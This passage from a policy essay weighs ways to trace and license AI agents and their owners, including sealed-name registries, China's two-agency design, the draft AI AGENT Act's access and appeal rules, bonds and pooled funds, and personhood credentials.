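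Counting agents reveals little about how many people are behind them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, or about 88 agents per person. Chan and colleagues describe a fraud that cost Spotify millions of dollars, in which one person generated music and streamed it through many fake accounts.

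An exemption should therefore excuse small deployers from audits, fees and detailed records, but not from naming a responsible person. Without that name, nobody could add up an operator's tasks to check that it is small enough to qualify. Gmail's rules for small and bulk senders work similarly. A large provider might still claim that each of its customers is a separate small deployer, so the law should count all tasks run on a company's service toward that company's total.

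The exemption works well for harms that grow with volume, such as spam, but poorly for a single task that does serious damage, such as breaking into a hospital's network.

### Naming the person for free, without certifying the model

A rule could require disclosure of who is responsible for an agent but not which model it uses. Self-run agents would then avoid the two hardest requirements, repeated testing and attestation hardware, but shops would lose a possible warning about which agents are easy to trick.

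Dishonest operators could also pay someone else to register. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, written by people who helped build a national identity system for agents in China, acknowledges this weakness. That system checks a person's identity once and then lets them link any number of agents to it, so a paid stand-in has to pass only one check. A cap on agents per person would limit this. Estonia's planned limit of one is tight for honest users, but even a cap of ten would stop one stand-in from registering thousands of agents.

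Registration would exclude few people if it were free and took minutes. Let's Encrypt achieved this for websites, but registering an agent also requires a person's name. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) states that EU law requires every member state to offer people a free digital identity wallet. An issuer's software could read a verified name from the wallet. People outside the EU would need another way to prove who they are.

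If several issuers competed, no single issuer could shut the neighbour out or charge her a high price. But careless issuers would attract fraudsters, and a person banned by one issuer could apply to another. Shops could stop accepting careless issuers, as browsers stopped accepting Symantec's certificates, though the largest shops would then have the kind of power over issuers that browser makers have over certificate authorities.

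Hosting companies could handle some of the work of identifying agents. Cloudflare reports that Amazon's AgentCore Browser, which runs browsers for other companies' agents, plans to replace its single signing key with a separate key for each customer. A start-up could then build its own reputation instead of sharing the host's.

### Keeping the name sealed

On 8 and 9 August 2026, the Center for AI Safety and Gillian Hadfield held a workshop for 25 people from universities, AI labs, industry, regulators and standards bodies. Participants designed a scheme around "pairwise pseudonymous identifiers", which are codes that don't reveal a name but that a registry can link to a legal person. In existing login systems, "pairwise" means each website sees a different code for the same user.

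A purchase might work like this:

1. The neighbour proves her identity to the registry, which stores her name and gives her agent a code.
2. Her agent orders an $80 pair of shoes and presents the code with a signature.
3. The shop decides how much to check. It can ignore the code, ask the registry whether the code is valid, or ask for part of the agent's profile, such as its spending limit.
4. The shop ships the shoes and saves the code with the order.

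Suppose the agent later orders forty pairs and the payment fails after the shop has sent them. An investigation could follow these steps:

1. The shop finds the code in its records and takes its evidence to a court.
2. The court decides whether the evidence justifies disclosure and, if so, orders the registry to name the person behind the code.
3. Investigators contact the neighbour and find out whether she, a prompt injection or a thief with her key caused the order.

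Arbel and colleagues compare this kind of arrangement to a credit card. The merchant can tell that the card is valid, but the bank keeps the customer's details private unless a legal process compels it to disclose them.

Hadfield and colleagues want a third party to run the registry and suggest that a neutral organisation could hold the most sensitive data. They don't name an operator or explain who would pay. They think industry could start without a new law or government body, so the operator might be a company with its own interests. If every shop checked every order with the operator, the operator would learn which shops the neighbour uses. Shops could avoid this by checking signed codes themselves, but they might then miss a recent revocation.

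If the registry reveals an agent owner's name only under a court order, small claims become harder to pursue, since few shops would go to court over $80. The registry could forward complaints to the owner without naming her. Giving an agent a different code at each shop also makes it harder for shops to warn each other about a repeat offender. A company could allege harm just to unmask a critic, so the court should usually hear from the owner before it orders disclosure.

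#### China's two-agency version

The Chinese system, which was due to launch in the third quarter of 2026, splits the information needed to trace an agent between two state bodies. The Ministry of Public Security can link a reference number to a person but doesn't know which agents that person has. The State Information Center can link the number to the agents but doesn't know the person's name. To trace an agent, a legal authority must get the number from the Center and then the name from the Ministry. Registration is voluntary, and shops never learn the person's name.

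*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* describes the limits of its own design. Both bodies belong to the same state, which can compel them to cooperate. The owner gets no notice of a trace, and no single body can audit the whole trace. Platforms can't ban a person, because she can link new agents. The registry can cut off all her agents at once if an authorised agency requests it, but the rules for appeals remain unsettled. Hiding names from shops thus leaves the registry with more power to exclude people.

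### Limits on refusal

An agent's identity is of little use if shops refuse to accept it. The U.S. Senate draft of the AI AGENT Act would require the largest platforms to admit registered agents on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms. Platforms could charge agents that exceed reasonable usage limits, but the fees would have to be reasonably proportional to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access. An agent that orders shoes twice a year should therefore pay nothing for access, although a platform might argue that unknown agents on home computers are riskier and should pay more.

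Suppose Amazon rejects the neighbour's registered agent because it fails a security standard. Amazon must file its standards with the FTC, which publishes them. It must also give her its reasons and report the denial to the FTC. She has 14 calendar days (a provisional figure in the draft) to fix the problem, but Amazon can keep her agent out until she shows that it complies. She can then appeal to the FTC, which may restore access if the denial was arbitrary or if Amazon's information didn't support the denial.

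A hobbyist could use this procedure but probably wouldn't, because buying the shoes by hand is quicker than writing an appeal. The draft also sets no deadline for the FTC's decision. Automatic access after, say, ten days would help her, but fraudsters could then get access by filing more appeals than the agency can review in that time. The public reports of denials may be more useful, since researchers could check whether a platform rejects self-run agents unusually often. The draft's rule that certifiers be independent of any single provider would help her less, because even an impartial certifier's tests could cost more than her agent is worth.

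Platforms may also be able to avoid the appeal process. They must give reasons and allow an appeal when they deny an agent under their privacy and security standards. But a separate clause, which provides no appeal, lets them refuse an agent that "repeatedly facilitates fraudulent or malicious activity". A platform could use this clause against a competitor, which would then have to file a general complaint.

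Guaranteed access also carries a safety risk. Platforms might have to admit agents that they distrust but can't yet show to be dangerous. Davis Wright Tremaine considers it an open question how far guaranteed access would give attackers more ways in.

### Smaller and shared bonds

A bond could be set at the amount an agent can spend. If the neighbour's bank caps her agent at $200 a month, a $200 deposit would cover a month of bad orders. At 5% interest, the deposit would cost her $10 a year, compared with the $3,500 that a small freight broker paid for a $75,000 bond. The deposit could fall far short if the agent caused harm without spending anything, for example by publishing a customer's medical records.

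Deployers could also share a fund to cover losses. Suppose 10,000 hobbyists pay $5 a year each, and one in 500 causes a $1,000 loss. The fund collects $50,000 and pays out $20,000, leaving $30,000 for administration and bad years. But careful members would be paying for careless ones, and all members would have less reason to supervise their agents. To limit this, the fund could make members pay the first $200 of any claim. It would also have to investigate claims, since a member and a shop could collude to invent a loss.

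### Why easy identities make newcomers suspect

None of these designs removes a conflict that Friedman and Resnick analysed with a simple game in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). Strangers meet in random pairs over many rounds, and each can cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets one point. If only one cheats, the cheat gets two points and the cooperator loses one. If both cheat, neither gets anything.

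If players can't change their names and usually stay for several rounds, they can all keep cooperating, because everyone can recognise and punish a cheat. But if new names are free and players trust newcomers, a player can cheat under a new name every round and earn two points instead of one.

Other participants can protect themselves by treating newcomers badly until they earn some trust. Friedman and Resnick prove that, once there are a few malicious players or occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement produces substantially more cooperation than this one. So a shop that distrusts the neighbour's unknown agent may be acting sensibly, given how easily a fraudster could start again under a new identity.

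An entry fee lets players trust newcomers, but it shuts out those who have little to gain from the game, and the same would happen with agents. To deter a fraudster who can earn $100 before a shop bans him, the fees, delay or lost trust that come with a new identity have to outweigh that $100. The neighbour's agent may save her only $40 worth of time a year, so a fee of more than $100 would stop her too, while a $20 fee would let both her and the fraudster in. A verified name adds the threat of a lawsuit, but it excludes people who lack documents or can't safely identify themselves.

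*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) says that, without a single registrar, stopping one operator from posing as many agents is an open problem. It mentions collateral as one possible basis for a solution. Collateral would make each extra identity costly, but a rich operator could still afford more identities than a poor one.

### One credential per person

Friedman and Resnick offer a partial answer, a pseudonym that its holder can't replace. An issuer would give each person one code for a whole field, such as online shopping, and encryption would keep the code separate from the person's name. Honest newcomers would pay nothing, and someone banned for cheating couldn't return under a new code.

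*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) develops a related idea for an internet full of AI. An issuer confirms that someone is a real person, and that person can then prove it to websites without revealing anything else. Each issuer gives a person at most one credential, but competition among issuers weakens this limit, because someone could still use five identities on a website that accepts five issuers.

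Existing schemes check people in different ways. World, a private company's system, scans irises and had verified about 18 million people by its own count. Idena made participants all take a test at the same time, but some rented their keys to "puppeteers". Porcelli proposes using European digital identity wallets. A person would show her wallet to one issuer and receive a limited number of tokens, which the issuer would sign without seeing them. Her browser would give one to each site that asks. She could let a program act within her quota, so her agent could use an online shop whatever model it runs on.

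These tokens would not make an agent traceable. Porcelli designed them so that neither the shop nor the issuer can find out who used one. A shop with forty unpaid orders would therefore have nobody to pursue, and a shop couldn't recognise a banned visitor who returned with another token. To solve these problems, the scheme would need a sealed name or a lasting code for each shop. Even its limit on identities depends on a restriction that the wallets don't yet apply.

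People could still rent out their credentials. If each person had only one, a fraudster would have to rent from 1,000 people to get 1,000 identities at one shop, but from only one person to get a single false identity.

Someone must also decide who counts as a separate person. Porcelli cites a proof that without a central authority, one party can always pose as many. People whose government doesn't recognise them might get no credential, and companies would need a different kind. A mistaken ban would also be much more serious than it is today, because the neighbour, like a fraudster, couldn't start again. She would need a quick appeal and bans that expire.

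### A strict licence and a light scheme compared

One possible package, the strict licence, combines Arbel and colleagues' full mandate, under which agents must register and shops must check them, with a certificate for each version and a $75,000 bond. Another, the light scheme, exempts ordinary errands. It requires free registration under a sealed name for bank accounts, large transfers and other risky actions, and audits only for operators with more than 100,000 tasks a year. It also requires large platforms to explain their refusals and allow appeals.

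| Deployer | Strict licence | Light tiered scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist who buys two pairs of shoes a year | Might pay $3,500 a year for the bond and can't keep a certificate if she often changes her agent; gives up or switches to Muse | Does nothing for shoes; registers free if her agent opens an account |
| Start-up with 10,000 bookings a year and four model versions | Might pay 35 cents a booking for the bond, plus four tests and the delays they cause | Registers once for free; faces audits only if it grows tenfold |
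| Large provider with a billion tasks a year | Spreads its costs over a billion tasks and may gain customers from deployers who give up | Registers and pays for audits; small competitors stay in the market |

The strict licence covers every agent, so it could have helped to trace the attack on Shambaugh and the false police tip. The light scheme would cover neither case unless lawmakers added public posts and official forms to its list. Neither design would have prevented the Hugging Face breach.

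However, the strict licence would give hobbyists a reason to hide their agents. An agent that controls an ordinary browser can often pass for a person, and an owner who would register it if registration were free might let it do so to avoid a $3,500 bill.

The light scheme could also become strict in practice if Amazon and a few other large shops required agents to have a registered identity for every purchase, even a pair of shoes. Lawmakers could forbid large platforms from asking for more than the law requires, but those platforms would then have to serve some agents they couldn't trace.
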